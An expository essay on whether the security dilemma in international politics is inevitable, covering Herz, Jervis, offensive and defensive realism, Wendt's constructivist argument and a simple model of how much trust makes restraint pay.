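# Is the Security Dilemma Inevitable? Constructivist and Critical Challenges

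## The security dilemma and the argument that it cannot be avoided

In the study of international politics, the security dilemma is a situation in which states that want only to be safe make one another less safe by arming. When one state strengthens its forces as a precaution, its neighbours cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, so they strengthen theirs. Scholars have used the idea to explain arms races, the outbreak of the First World War and the ethnic wars of the 1990s. Many of them also argue that states cannot avoid the dilemma, because it results from the absence of a world government. The argument for this claim has several steps, and critics disagree about which one to reject.

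In this literature, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce agreements. It does not mean chaos, since two states can trade, sign treaties and live in peace for a century under anarchy. *Self-help* is a condition in which each state treats its security as its own responsibility alone. Self-help is a way of behaving, so the claim that it follows from the mere absence of an authority needs an argument, though writers often conflate the two.

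Suppose two states share a border, each has ten brigades, and neither wants the other's land. The northern state, worried by unrest in a third country, raises two more, giving it twelve to the south's ten. It truthfully says the new troops are for defence, but a government planning an invasion would say the same, so the south raises three. The north knows that its own two brigades were harmless, wonders why the south needs thirteen, and raises another three. The south then raises two. Each state now has fifteen brigades, higher taxes and a neighbour better equipped to invade it. But if the south had kept to ten, its safety would have depended on a promise that no court could enforce.

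### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

The term "security dilemma" comes from John Herz, a German Jewish exile who made his career in American political science. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) starts from groups that live alongside one another with no higher unity over them. Each has to worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate it. To escape the power of others, it acquires more power itself, which makes the others more insecure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". Herz thought the dilemma applied to individuals as well as states and had arisen wherever such a society had existed.

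Herz was a realist, and realists treat competition for power as the basic fact of international politics, but he did not think that people naturally crave power. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, stresses that the fear in Herz's account comes from uncertainty about what others intend, and that Herz repeatedly used this point to distinguish himself from Hans Morgenthau, the most prominent realist of the day. On Herz's account, the dilemma can arise even when no one intends harm.

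Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, published an idea similar to Herz's in *History and Human Relations* (1951). In a passage reprinted in an E-International Relations essay on the dilemma, he writes that you know you mean the other man no harm, but you never properly remember that he "cannot see the inside of your mind". According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz traced fear to a structure of separate groups, while Butterfield traced it to people's inability to grasp how their own peaceful moves look from outside, which he called the "irreducible dilemma". Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion, as *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) recounts, whereas Herz thought empathy could do more to overcome it.

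If the circle is as vicious as Herz made it, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked a generation later in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, "why are we not all dead?" In his definition, the dilemma arises because many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less secure. People can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows or avoiding dark streets. Before 1914, by contrast, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion, but argued that British superiority posed no corresponding danger to Germany. He overlooked the danger to German trade and colonies, which the Germans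 knew were vulnerable to British ships.

Jervis then proposed two variables that decide how severe the dilemma is.

One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. This depends partly on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If it must spend fifty cents, an extra $100 million on one side requires $50 million on the other, then at most $25 million in reply, and the exchange dies away after about $200 million in all. If it must spend a dollar fifty, the same $100 million leads to $150 million, then $225 million, and nothing in the exchange itself stops it. Timing also matters. Where the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, a crisis can push even a contented state into attacking, because waiting may mean defeat.

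The second variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Where states can buy arms that only protect, they can make themselves safer without threatening others, and Jervis thought this came close to abolishing the dilemma. Fixed fortifications are the clearest case. Another is Russia's railway gauge, which was broader than its neighbours' and so complicated supply both for armies invading Russia and for Russian armies invading its neighbours. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its advancing troops.

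Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States content with what they have behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | A dilemma exists, but states can often find policies that keep all of them safe. Most periods of history fit here. |
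| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, though aggression remains possible. States get warning of it. | Doubly stable. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy, and gain little by attacking. |

The case of 1914 challenges the view that anarchy alone creates the danger. European leaders had watched Bismarck win quick, easy wars and expected the next one to go the same way, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis even claimed that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood the technology they already had. Elsewhere in the same article, he doubts that anyone could have told offensive from defensive forces in those decades, which would leave Europe with a mild dilemma rather than none. Either way, a mistaken belief about weapons caused much of the damage, and anarchy does not determine such beliefs.

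### Offensive and defensive realism

Realists disagree about what anarchy forces states to do. *Offensive realism* is the theory that anarchy drives great powers to seek as much power as they can get. Its leading exponent, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, sets it out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that no authority stands above states, that great powers always have some ability to attack, that none can be certain of the others' intentions, that survival is their first goal, and that they act rationally. He concludes that the strongest state is the safest, so even a state with no desire for conquest should take power from rivals when the likely gains outweigh the losses. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still treats great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of states. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's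 World*, called the theory a major advance but thought its pessimism not fully justified, since it gives little room to institutions or domestic politics. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, makes the more basic objection that the assumptions, as Mearsheimer states them, do not lead to a relentless pursuit of supremacy. Mearsheimer also claims Herz as a forerunner, but Stirk argues that this misreads Herz, whose states seek security rather than chances to gain at others' expense.

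*Defensive realism* is the theory that anarchy often lets states find security through restraint and cooperation. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the usual reference for it, and the two variables in Jervis's article supply much of its detail. Defensive realists accept that no one protects states and that intentions are uncertain. But they argue that conquest is usually hard and that a state which grows too strong frightens others into combining against it, so a sensible government will often stop seeking power once it has enough to be secure. When attack is easy and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, however, defensive realists expect much the same behaviour as offensive realists do.

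### The argument, step by step

The case for inevitability lies scattered across several authors. What follows is a reconstruction, and probably none of them would sign it without changes.

1. There is no authority above states that can protect them or enforce agreements (anarchy).
2. No state can be sure of another's present intentions, still less of its future ones.
3. The means by which a state defends itself can also threaten others.
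4. A prudent state must therefore assume the worst about others, and arm accordingly.
5. Other states answer in kind.

Conclusion: every anarchy produces mutual insecurity, even among states that want only to be safe.

Everyone in the debate accepts premise 1, and nearly everyone accepts premise 2. Governments keep secrets, and on important matters they sometimes lie. Even an honest government cannot speak for its successors. As Jervis noted, minds change, new leaders come to power and new opportunities appear. Booth and Wheeler call this uncertainty "unresolvable", even though they reject the argument's conclusion.

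Premise 3, that arms can be used for both defence and attack, usually holds. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, Posen (1993) thought that offensive and defensive forces had rarely been clearly distinct, especially on land. Analysts used to cite Finland, Sweden and Switzerland as countries with defensive armies, but these armies looked harmless largely because their likeliest opponent was the Soviet Union. Against a neighbour of similar size and armament, they would have had considerable power to attack. However, a premise that only usually holds cannot support a conclusion about every anarchy.

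Most of the dispute concerns premise 4. Its best-known formulation is Posen's claim that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Booth and Wheeler quote this as a general rule of statecraft, but Posen was describing only states whose offensive and defensive forces are more or less identical, so that nobody can infer intentions from equipment. Mearsheimer argues more broadly that in international politics "God helps those who help themselves", a line quoted in Times Higher Education's *Losers locked in an endless game*, because a threatened state has no central authority to turn to.

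Read as a universal rule, premise 4 ignores how greatly the consequences of being wrong vary. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable political order, could watch disturbances on the Continent, wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, and still act in time. Austria had strong powers on several sides and feared that revolution abroad would spread, so it might have been lost by the time the evidence was clear. Austria claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, and Britain rejected the idea. Both faced the same anarchy and uncertainty, but only Austria had to behave as premise 4 requires of all states. Defenders of premise 4 also have to show that an attack is nearly always too likely for trust to be reasonable.

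Premise 5 adds the *spiral*, a worsening cycle of measures and countermeasures. Leaders often speed it up by failing to imagine that others could fear them. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed before a Senate committee that only a country contemplating aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty, and quoted the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate the reasoning behind the spiral: if we threaten no one, then anyone who objects to our arms must be hostile, and the objection becomes a reason for more arms. Foreign Policy's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* finds the same reasoning in a much later NATO video that dismissed Russian fears of the alliance as myths. Posen doubts that better understanding would always help, since the situation can compel leaders to take the same steps even when they foresee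 the consequences.

### Two games

Whether it is prudent to arm depends on what each side most wants, and theorists use two simple games to distinguish the possibilities. In the *stag hunt*, which comes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he leaves only if he suspects that someone else is about to leave. In the arms version, each side most prefers mutual restraint but will arm if it expects the other to arm, which is why some writers call the game a trust dilemma.

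In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, because it gains an advantage over an unarmed rival and avoids defeat by an armed one. So both arm, though both would have preferred mutual restraint to mutual arming. Trust does not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would have even more reason to exploit it. Repetition can help. If the two sides expect to keep meeting indefinitely, the gain from one betrayal may be worth less than the cooperation it destroys, and Jervis pointed out that the game then becomes much more like a stag hunt.

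The argument for inevitability is far stronger if states are in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma than if they are in a stag hunt. Which game they are in depends on what they value and which outcomes they consider. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compares the results if only Britain builds, if only Russia builds, and if both build, but omits the possibility that neither does, and concludes that Britain should build.

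### Three senses of "inevitable"

People who call the security dilemma inevitable may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

They may mean that anarchy *entails* the dilemma. On this reading, mutual insecurity follows logically from the absence of a higher authority, regardless of geography, technology or belief. This is the strongest claim, and if it were true, only a world government could end the dilemma. It is also the easiest to refute, because one coherent description of an anarchy whose members do not fear each other would disprove it. The five premises do not establish it, because premises 2 and 3 are facts about minds and weapons that do not follow from premise 1.

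They may mean, more modestly, that the dilemma is bound to arise wherever anarchy holds. On this reading, the people and weapons in any real anarchy will produce it sooner or later, even if logic does not require them to. Herz's "wherever" is a claim of this kind, and it must be tested against the historical record. Posen came close to a new test by treating the collapse of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union as new anarchies, in which ethnic groups suddenly had to protect themselves. Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims were at war by 1993, while Russians and Ukrainians were still getting along relatively well. Posen traced much of the difference to local conditions, such as pockets of one group inside another's territory that only a rapid attack seemed able to save. Russia's later seizure of Crimea and invasion of Ukraine make the peaceful case less reassuring, though they do not settle whether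 fear or ambition was at work. Anarchy was common to all these cases, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between them.

Or they may mean that the dilemma is *impossible to leave once formed*. This is separate from the claim that it must form. Two states might become rivals through an avoidable blunder and then find that neither dares to disarm first. It is also possible that every anarchy begins in fear and some grow out of it. Booth and Wheeler sort views on escape into three "logics". Fatalists hold that states can never escape security competition. Mitigators think that states can dampen it for a time, through treaties, institutions and habits of diplomacy, but never eliminate it. Transcenders think that human beings make their own societies and could in principle build a global community of trust, however improbable it looks now. Offensive realism is the clearest modern case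 of fatalism. Herz is harder to place, because Stirk describes him as asking how states might transcend the existing order while never having more than guarded hopes that they would.

The main challengers dispute different steps in the argument. Constructivists hold that shared ideas as well as material power shape what states want. Alexander Wendt, the best-known of them, disputes the unstated step from anarchy in premise 1 to the self-help assumed in premise 4. Booth and Wheeler accept the uncertainty in premise 2 but deny that it obliges anyone to assume the worst, as premise 4 says. Shiping Tang, who defines the security dilemma more narrowly, argues that the arming and counter-arming in premise 5 do not establish that one exists, since a state that arms against a real predator is not in a security dilemma. Critical theorists of security question the "prudent state" of premise 4, asking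 who within it decides what counts as a threat and whom the weapons make safe.

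## Wendt's argument that anarchy does not by itself produce self-help

Waltz treated self-help as part of anarchy. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, argued that self-help does not follow from anarchy, either logically or causally. He agreed that states today live in a competitive, self-help world, but argued that this resulted from how they have treated one another, and that anarchy only allowed it.

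If the logical part of Wendt's argument is right, anarchy does not imply the security dilemma, and if the causal part is right, anarchy does not inevitably cause one either. Wendt was much more guarded about whether states can escape a security dilemma they are already in.

### What Waltz's definition leaves out

Waltz defined the structure of a political system by its ordering principle, the division of tasks among its members and the distribution of capabilities. In international politics the ordering principle is anarchy, and the division of tasks drops out because all states do much the same jobs. Wendt argued that the two remaining elements, anarchy and the distribution of capabilities, predict very little. They are not enough to predict whether two states will be friends or enemies, whether they will recognize each other's sovereignty, or whether either will want to overturn the existing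 order.

Canada and Cuba, for instance, are both close to the United States and far weaker than it, yet American military power means something different to each. During the Cold War, Washington worried about Soviet missiles but not British ones. Wendt later made the same point in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), arguing that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones do, although the number of warheads alone would suggest the opposite.

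Wendt concluded that Waltz's definition needs a further element, which he called the structure of identities and interests. An identity is an actor's fairly stable understanding of its role in relation to others, such as loyal ally or leader of the free world. Interests depend on identities. Professors, for example, have an interest in research because research is part of being a professor. He thought the United States and the former Soviet Union showed this dependence in the early 1990s, when each had lost its enemy and seemed unsure of its interests.

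These identities are *intersubjective*, meaning that actors share them and no single actor can change them alone. A professor who forgot what a university is would lose the job, but the role of professor would remain. If the whole society forgot, there would be no more professors or students, even though the people and buildings would still be there.

Wendt defined an institution as any relatively stable set of identities and interests. This is broader than the usual scholarly meaning, which tends to be limited to cooperative arrangements such as treaties. It includes hostility, because two enemies also share an understanding of what they are to each other and how enemies behave. Self-help is therefore an institution, and only one of several that could exist under anarchy.

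The examples show that fear does not follow from anarchy and power alone, since the same anarchy and a similar gap in power go with fear in one capital and calm in another. They are less conclusive about what else accounts for the difference. Cuba has reasons to fear the United States that require no theory of identity, such as the US-sponsored invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. A defensive realist could say that governments judge intentions from past conduct, and that this is evidence rather than culture. The realist Stephen Walt had already argued that states respond to threats rather than to power as such, which Wendt welcomed as an important revision of Waltz. But beliefs about a neighbour's intentions can vary while every state goes on looking after itself. To show that self-help is optional, Wendt needs the stronger point that shared ideas also shape what states want.

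### Three security systems

To show what the alternatives to self-help might be, Wendt described three ways states can relate their own security to that of others.

In a *competitive* system, each state sees another's gain as its own loss. It infers intentions from capabilities and worries about falling behind. In the extreme case, Hobbes's war of all against all, states can hardly act together. In an *individualistic* system, states are indifferent to one another's security. They care about how well they do, not who does better, so they can cooperate, though each is tempted to free-ride on others' efforts. In a *cooperative* system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all. Such systems range from loose concerts of powers to full collective security, in which every member defends any member under attack.

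In competitive systems states wish their neighbours ill, while in individualistic systems they are indifferent to them. Both are forms of self-help, because each state treats its security as its own responsibility, but Wendt described the competitive systems as the ones prone to security dilemmas. So even a proof that anarchy always produces self-help would not show that the security dilemma is inevitable, unless it also showed that indifferent states must become hostile.

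To examine whether states must begin in self-help, Wendt imagined them before their first contact with one another. He assumed they had only an apparatus of government and a wish to survive. In his view, these do not make states selfish, because nothing yet determines whether they will see the survival of others as a threat to their own or as part of it. He held that even the stag hunt presupposes too much, because its players start with selfish interests that they must have acquired somewhere.

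This is not entirely convincing. A state that wants to preserve itself and has no view about anyone else looks much like a member of the individualistic system, which Wendt himself counted as self-help. He replied that a state has no "self" to be selfish about until it has dealt with others. In the later book he conceded that new anarchies are, other things being equal, more likely to start with self-help than with mutual aid, because experiments in social psychology suggest that people almost always favour members of their own group. But he pointed out that favouring one's own group is different from attacking others, and that separate groups can come to see themselves as parts of a larger one.

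### How states learn to be enemies

If self-help is not part of what anarchy is, something must bring it about. Wendt proposed a repeating loop of action, interpretation and response. The two neighbours with ten brigades each can illustrate it:

1. Something happens that calls for action. Unrest breaks out in a third country.
2. The first state defines the situation, using what it already believes about itself and others. The north decides that the unrest could spread.
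3. The first state acts. The north raises two brigades.
4. The second state interprets this action and defines the situation for itself. The south asks what the brigades are for.
5. The second state acts, and its action starts the next round.

At the fourth step the south judges the move by what it can see, such as the number of troops and their direction, and by what it would itself mean by such a move. Whatever it decides, both sides finish the round with expectations about each other, which they carry into the next one. Some beliefs bring rewards and others bring trouble, and after enough rounds the surviving beliefs become stable ideas of who the other state is.

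When the south answered with three brigades of its own, the two states ended up with fifteen each. If instead the two armies had been exchanging officers for thirty years, and the north had stationed its new brigades on the far frontier and invited southern observers, the south might have done nothing. The north would then have learned that it could prepare for trouble elsewhere without alarming its neighbour. In both cases there is no world government, and the south cannot be sure what the north intends. The outcomes differ because the two sides started with different expectations in each case, and their actions confirmed those expectations.

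The loop also changes how each state sees itself. Wendt borrowed from sociology the idea of the "looking-glass self", that people form a sense of who they are from how others treat them. On this account, a state whose neighbours keep threatening it learns to see itself as having to fend for itself, while one whose neighbours show concern for its safety can come to identify with them.

In the usual account of a spiral, such as Jervis's, both governments misread each other but still want only to be safe. Wendt argues that what they want can also change, so that a state which armed out of fear may come to see its neighbour's losses as its own gains. A long spiral could then turn a stag hunt into something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and clearing up the original misunderstanding would no longer be enough to end it.

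States do not have equal influence over what they learn from one another. Wendt added in 1999 that the stronger side can reward behaviour that fits its view of the relationship and punish behaviour that does not, until the weaker side adapts. He quoted the political scientist Karl Deutsch's definition of power as "the ability to afford not to learn". Realists could fairly object that material power therefore still matters, since it helps to decide whose ideas prevail. Wendt answered that what counts as power depends on the relationship. Nuclear weapons, for example, are of little use to a state that wants another to become its trading partner.

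The evidence for the causal claim is weaker than the case for the logical one. Wendt called the mirror theory crude. He illustrated it with imaginary meetings, including one with visitors from space, and remarked in a footnote that a systematic study of real first contacts would be interesting. He also conceded that the circumstances of a first meeting might allow only self-regarding states to survive. In that case states would still have learned their selfishness from one another, but realists could safely assume it.

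### What anarchy permits and what states do

Wendt's case also relies on a distinction that Waltz drew in an earlier book, *Man, the State, and War* (1959). A *permissive cause* is a condition that allows an event by not preventing it, and an *efficient cause* brings the event about. In a burglary, the unlocked door is a permissive cause and the burglar's decision to steal is an efficient one. Waltz wrote that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them", which makes anarchy a permissive cause. The efficient causes in that book lie in human nature and in the domestic politics of particular states, including predatory states whose attacks force others to respond in kind.

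Wendt accepted this but accused Waltz of not sticking to it. Waltz had moved from claiming that war is always possible under anarchy to claiming that it may break out at any moment, which is about likelihood and needs separate support. By 1979, in *Theory of International Politics*, anarchy seemed to produce power politics by itself. Wendt wanted to treat anarchy as a permissive cause again. If the efficient causes of insecurity are what states do, then anarchies can differ as much as the conduct of their members.

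Wendt blamed *reification* for the common belief that self-help is a fact of nature. He took the term from the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, and it means treating a product of human activity as if humans had not produced it. He argued that realists reify self-help when they observe that states look after themselves, conclude that anarchy requires it, and recommend that governments act accordingly. Governments that take this advice distrust their neighbours and arm against them, which gives the neighbours good reason to do the same. Wendt called realism a self-fulfilling prophecy because power politics helps to create the disorder it is supposed to manage.

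In the later book, Wendt compared this to traffic lights. Drivers who all believe red means stop will stop at red, and each stop confirms the belief. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise both believed they were enemies, and by acting on that belief, each gave the other more reason to hold it.

Wendt objected to every government following the advice to practise power politics and then citing the result as evidence that the advice was sound. A government whose neighbours all practise power politics may still be wise to do the same, because the self-fulfilling prophecy has by then come true. Wendt also allowed that some states really do want to conquer others, in which case power politics is as much a result of conflict as a cause of it.

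### Three cultures of anarchy

In 1999 Wendt reworked the three security systems into three cultures of anarchy, which he named after philosophers. Each is based on the role that states assign to one another.

In a Hobbesian culture, states take the role of enemies. They do not accept each other's right to exist and will not willingly limit their violence. In a Lockean culture they are rivals, who may fight over territory or advantage but recognize each other's sovereignty and do not try to destroy each other. In a Kantian culture they are friends, who settle their disputes without war or the threat of it and fight as a team if an outsider threatens any of them. Unlike allies, friends expect the relationship to last. The United States and Canada quarrel over fishing and trade, but the United States does not consider using force to get its way, despite its overwhelming military superiority.

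Wendt thought that European states had lived mainly in a Lockean culture since the seventeenth century, and that the rest of the world had since joined them. His best evidence is how rarely modern states die. He cited the sociologist David Strang, who found that since 1415, states that European powers recognized as sovereign have survived at a much higher rate than those they did not. Singapore and Monaco flourish today, though they are weaker in relative terms than the Aztec and Inca states that the Spanish destroyed. Neither could defend itself against a determined great power, so the restraint of stronger states must partly explain why both survive.

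This led Wendt to revise his use of the term "self-help". In 1992 he applied it to any system in which states do not identify with one another's security. By 1999 he argued that only the Hobbesian culture is a true self-help system and that the Lockean culture is only partly one, because its weaker members depend on others leaving them alone. Under his 1992 definition, Lockean states still practise self-help most of the time, but in much safer surroundings.

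Wendt also held that security dilemmas are especially acute in a Hobbesian culture because of the intentions states attribute to one another, not because of the nature of their weapons, which Jervis had made central. The two explanations are compatible, and the outbreak of war in 1914 suggests that both are needed. The powers that went to war that year belonged to a Lockean culture by Wendt's dating, but their belief that attack had the advantage still made them dangerous to one another.

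A state can internalize any of these cultures to three degrees. It may follow the rules because others force it to, because doing so serves its interests, or because it regards them as legitimate. Wendt illustrated these degrees by asking why the United States does not conquer the Bahamas. No other state could stop it, so force is not the reason. Weighing the gains and losses would probably lead it to reject conquest, but he doubted that anyone in Washington had ever done so. He concluded that the United States has internalized the rule of sovereignty so fully that it does not consider conquest. A culture shapes what states want, as well as how they behave, only at this third degree.

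Combining the cultures with the degrees gives nine possibilities:

| | Force | Self-interest | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hobbesian (enemies)** | Peaceable states fight without limits because an aggressor leaves them no choice, as Napoleon and Hitler did. | States seize territory because they expect a competitor to take it otherwise. | States value the struggle itself and need an enemy to know who they are. |
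| **Lockean (rivals)** | Would-be conquerors give way to superior power, as Iraq did in Kuwait. | States respect sovereignty because it serves their trade or security. | The United States does not think of conquering the Bahamas. |
| **Kantian (friends)** | Fear of nuclear war or environmental collapse compels states to cooperate. | States help one another for as long as it pays. | States count one another's security as part of their own. |

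The grid separates how violent a system is from how deeply its members share ideas, which scholars often treat as the same thing. States can hold deep common ideas about enmity, and they can keep the peace only out of fear. So whether a system has been violent or peaceful does not prove realism right or wrong.

The columns are hard to tell apart in practice. A state that respects a border on principle and one that respects it out of self-interest behave identically until conquest becomes easy. Wendt admitted that even force and self-interest are hard to distinguish, and treated the choice among the columns as an empirical question in each case. To answer it, a historian needs to know how officials reasoned, including which options they never considered, and records are poor evidence of that.

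### Constructed but hard to change

Wendt explicitly rejected some readers' assumption that "socially constructed" means "optional", and he gave two reasons why states may be unable to change what they have made.

Each state must take the existing system as given. In a self-help system, states gain by competing and lose by being generous, whatever they believe about the system's origins. A state that disarmed because it accepted Wendt's argument would still have armed neighbours. Institutions are intersubjective, meaning that they rest on shared expectations, so a government that changes its own mind cannot by itself change what the others expect.

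States also have a stake in their established roles. Giving up a role creates uncertainty and means breaking commitments to voters and allies. The more central a role is, the more strongly states resist giving it up. Wendt thought the United States would defend its identity as leader of anticommunist crusades more stubbornly than its identity as a promoter of human rights.

Wendt therefore conceded that a realist could accept his whole account of how self-help arises and still maintain that states can almost never get out of it. He proposed some ways out, including mutual recognition of sovereignty and deliberate efforts at reassurance, but he did not claim that they are always open. On whether states can leave a security dilemma once it has formed, Wendt is closer to a moderate realist than his title suggests.

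In the later book, Wendt reversed the usual expectation, writing that "it is Realists who should think that cultural change is easy". If shared ideas matter as little as realists say, they should change easily when circumstances do. Hostility that rests only on fear should fade once the fear has gone. But if two nations have come to define themselves partly by their hostility, it may outlast its causes, because peace would threaten their sense of who they are.

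Wendt added that cultures of anarchy rarely slip backwards. He did not think progress towards a Kantian culture was inevitable, but he expected states to defend rights they had already won, much as citizens rarely lose the vote once they have it, except after severe shocks such as an invasion from outside the system or a revolution inside a member state. Russia tested this expectation in 2022 when it sent an army towards Kyiv, having accepted Ukraine's borders by treaty in the 1990s. One such attack does not return the world to a Hobbesian culture, and most states still treat their neighbours as rivals at worst. But it suggests that Russia had respected Ukrainian sovereignty only because of force or self-interest, which few observers could have established beforehand.

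### States as persons, and the politics inside them

Wendt's account reads like a story about two strangers getting to know each other. An obvious objection is that states, unlike people, have no childhood or feelings, so a theory of how individuals acquire a sense of self may not apply to them. Many scholars hold that "the state" is a convenient fiction and that only officials, bureaucracies and citizens act. Even the realist Robert Gilpin conceded that the state does not really exist.

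In 1992 Wendt gave two reasons for the analogy between states and persons. The first was that the scholars he was criticizing already treated states as persons. The second was that states consist of people who treat one another's states as having interests and fears. He called the analogy "merely suggestive". The first reason is fair in an argument with Waltz, who could hardly object to an assumption he shared, but it gives nobody else grounds to believe that assumption.

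By 1999 Wendt was defending the bolder claim that states really are agents, mainly on the grounds that treating them as agents predicts behaviour well. If an observer on 21 June 1941 had attributed to the German state an intention to invade the Soviet Union the next day, they would have correctly predicted the behaviour of millions of people, which would have been very hard to do by studying each person separately. Wendt thought it would be a miracle if an idea that predicted so well referred to nothing real. A state also outlasts its personnel, and its rules turn individuals' acts into acts of the whole, so that a soldier who kills in battle kills on the state's behalf.

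This is a good argument that states can have intentions, but a weaker one for the mirror theory, in which a state learns who it is from how its neighbours treat it. A state needs plans and a chain of command to intend an invasion. Learning an identity from others requires something more like a shared memory, and some process by which foreign conduct changes what millions of citizens or a few hundred officials take their country to be. Wendt did say that a state's members share a story about themselves, but the example of 1941 does not show how other states change that story.

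Wendt also listed ways in which states differ from persons. One that bears directly on the security dilemma is that states may be easier to read than people, because their decision procedures are written down, their officials argue in public, and their citizens talk to foreigners. Butterfield's point that the other man cannot see inside your mind would then apply less strongly to governments, or at least to open ones. Wendt cautioned that outsiders may not know which of many official statements to believe, and that governments keep secrets for security. Openness today also does not reveal what the next government will want.

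A second objection is that Wendt left out domestic politics. In 1992 Wendt said that he, like Waltz, did so to isolate the effects of anarchy, not because he thought domestic politics unimportant. In the 1999 book he added that he was building a theory of the international system, not of any one country's foreign policy, and that other groups still influence organized violence mainly through states. He also observed that governments face many rules at home and a different set abroad, which makes it reasonable to study the two separately.

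This defence works for the logical claim. If states become selfish only because of militarist parties or ambitious generals, then anarchy alone did not make them selfish, which is all Wendt needed to show. The causal claim is more vulnerable. The mirror theory traces states' identities to their dealings with one another, but a government's view of the world may come mainly from its own parties, army and ideology. Wendt acknowledged that domestic factors heavily influence state identities, and that some states, such as Albania and Burma, had dealt with others so little that the international system can hardly have formed them. He also accepted, in the 1992 article, that if domestic factors turned out to matter most, theorists of the international system would have better grounds for taking identities as given, as realists do. Self-help would still not follow from anarchy alone, but two states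 could remain enemies for reasons internal to each, however carefully either tried to reassure the other.

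## Predators, uncertain futures and the case for assuming the worst

According to premise 4, a prudent state must assume the worst about others and arm accordingly. This conflicts with Wendt's account of how states become enemies, in which a state learns what another is like from the other's actions. A realist will object that waiting to learn can be fatal.

Wendt examined the premise through an imaginary first meeting between two actors. Both want to survive and have some material power, but neither has a drive for conquest or glory, and they have no history together. Realists would probably advise each to treat the other as hostile, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replied that the same risk exists within every country, and that society would be impossible if people based every decision on the worst that might happen. He held that people mostly, and rightly, base decisions on what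 is probable, and that they learn the probabilities from what others do.

He then imagined contact with an alien civilization. If the aliens appeared with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, humans would treat them as a threat. If a single ship came with what seemed to be a message of peace, humans would stay alert but would probably try to reassure the visitors, because attacking at once might turn a powerful stranger into an enemy. Until the aliens did something, humans could not estimate the danger from the situation itself.

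The comparison with domestic society makes Wendt's case look stronger than it is, since people at home can ignore remote dangers partly because the police and the courts deal with them. The alien example is also weak, because a hostile fleet would have destroyed New York by the time its intentions were clear. Both points show that mistakes do more harm under anarchy, which is a good reason for a state to demand better odds before trusting anyone, but they do not show that it should disregard the odds.

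Davide Fiammenghi (2018), in *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense; otherwise, wrong*, objected that the alien example refutes only the extreme view that the mere sight of weapons triggers fear. As he understands realism, anarchy makes rivals more dangerous to each other over many rounds of action and reaction, but does not compel them to assume the worst at the outset. If he is right, realists do not need premise 4 in its universal form, but they would then need to show how much doubt is enough to make a peaceful state arm.

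### How much trust is enough

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and arming. Four letters stand for how good each outcome is for one of them:

- *a*: both show restraint
- *b*: it arms and the other shows restraint
- *c*: both arm
- *d*: it shows restraint and the other arms

Let *p* be the chance that the other shows restraint. On average, restraint is then worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*, and arming is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Suppose also that *a* exceeds *b*, as in the stag hunt, and that *c* exceeds *d*, because a state would rather meet an armed rival armed than unarmed. Restraint pays when

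*p* > (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

Here *c* − *d* is the loss from trusting a rival that arms, and *a* − *b* is the loss from arming against a rival that would have shown restraint. The second loss might consist of money, trade and goodwill. The larger *c* − *d* is compared with *a* − *b*, the more confident a state needs to be that its rival will show restraint before trusting it.

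| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Restraint pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 (67%) |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −10 | 12/13 (92%) |
| 4 | 3 | −8 | −10 | 2/3 (67%) |
| 15 | 3 | 2 | −10 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No value is high enough |

Under premise 4, a state should assume the worst, which means ignoring *p*. The worst result of restraint is *d* and the worst result of arming is *c*, so the state arms whenever *c* exceeds *d*, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the other state will not arm. Under the formula, it should arm at every level of trust only if the loss from misplaced trust is infinite or *a* is no greater than *b*.

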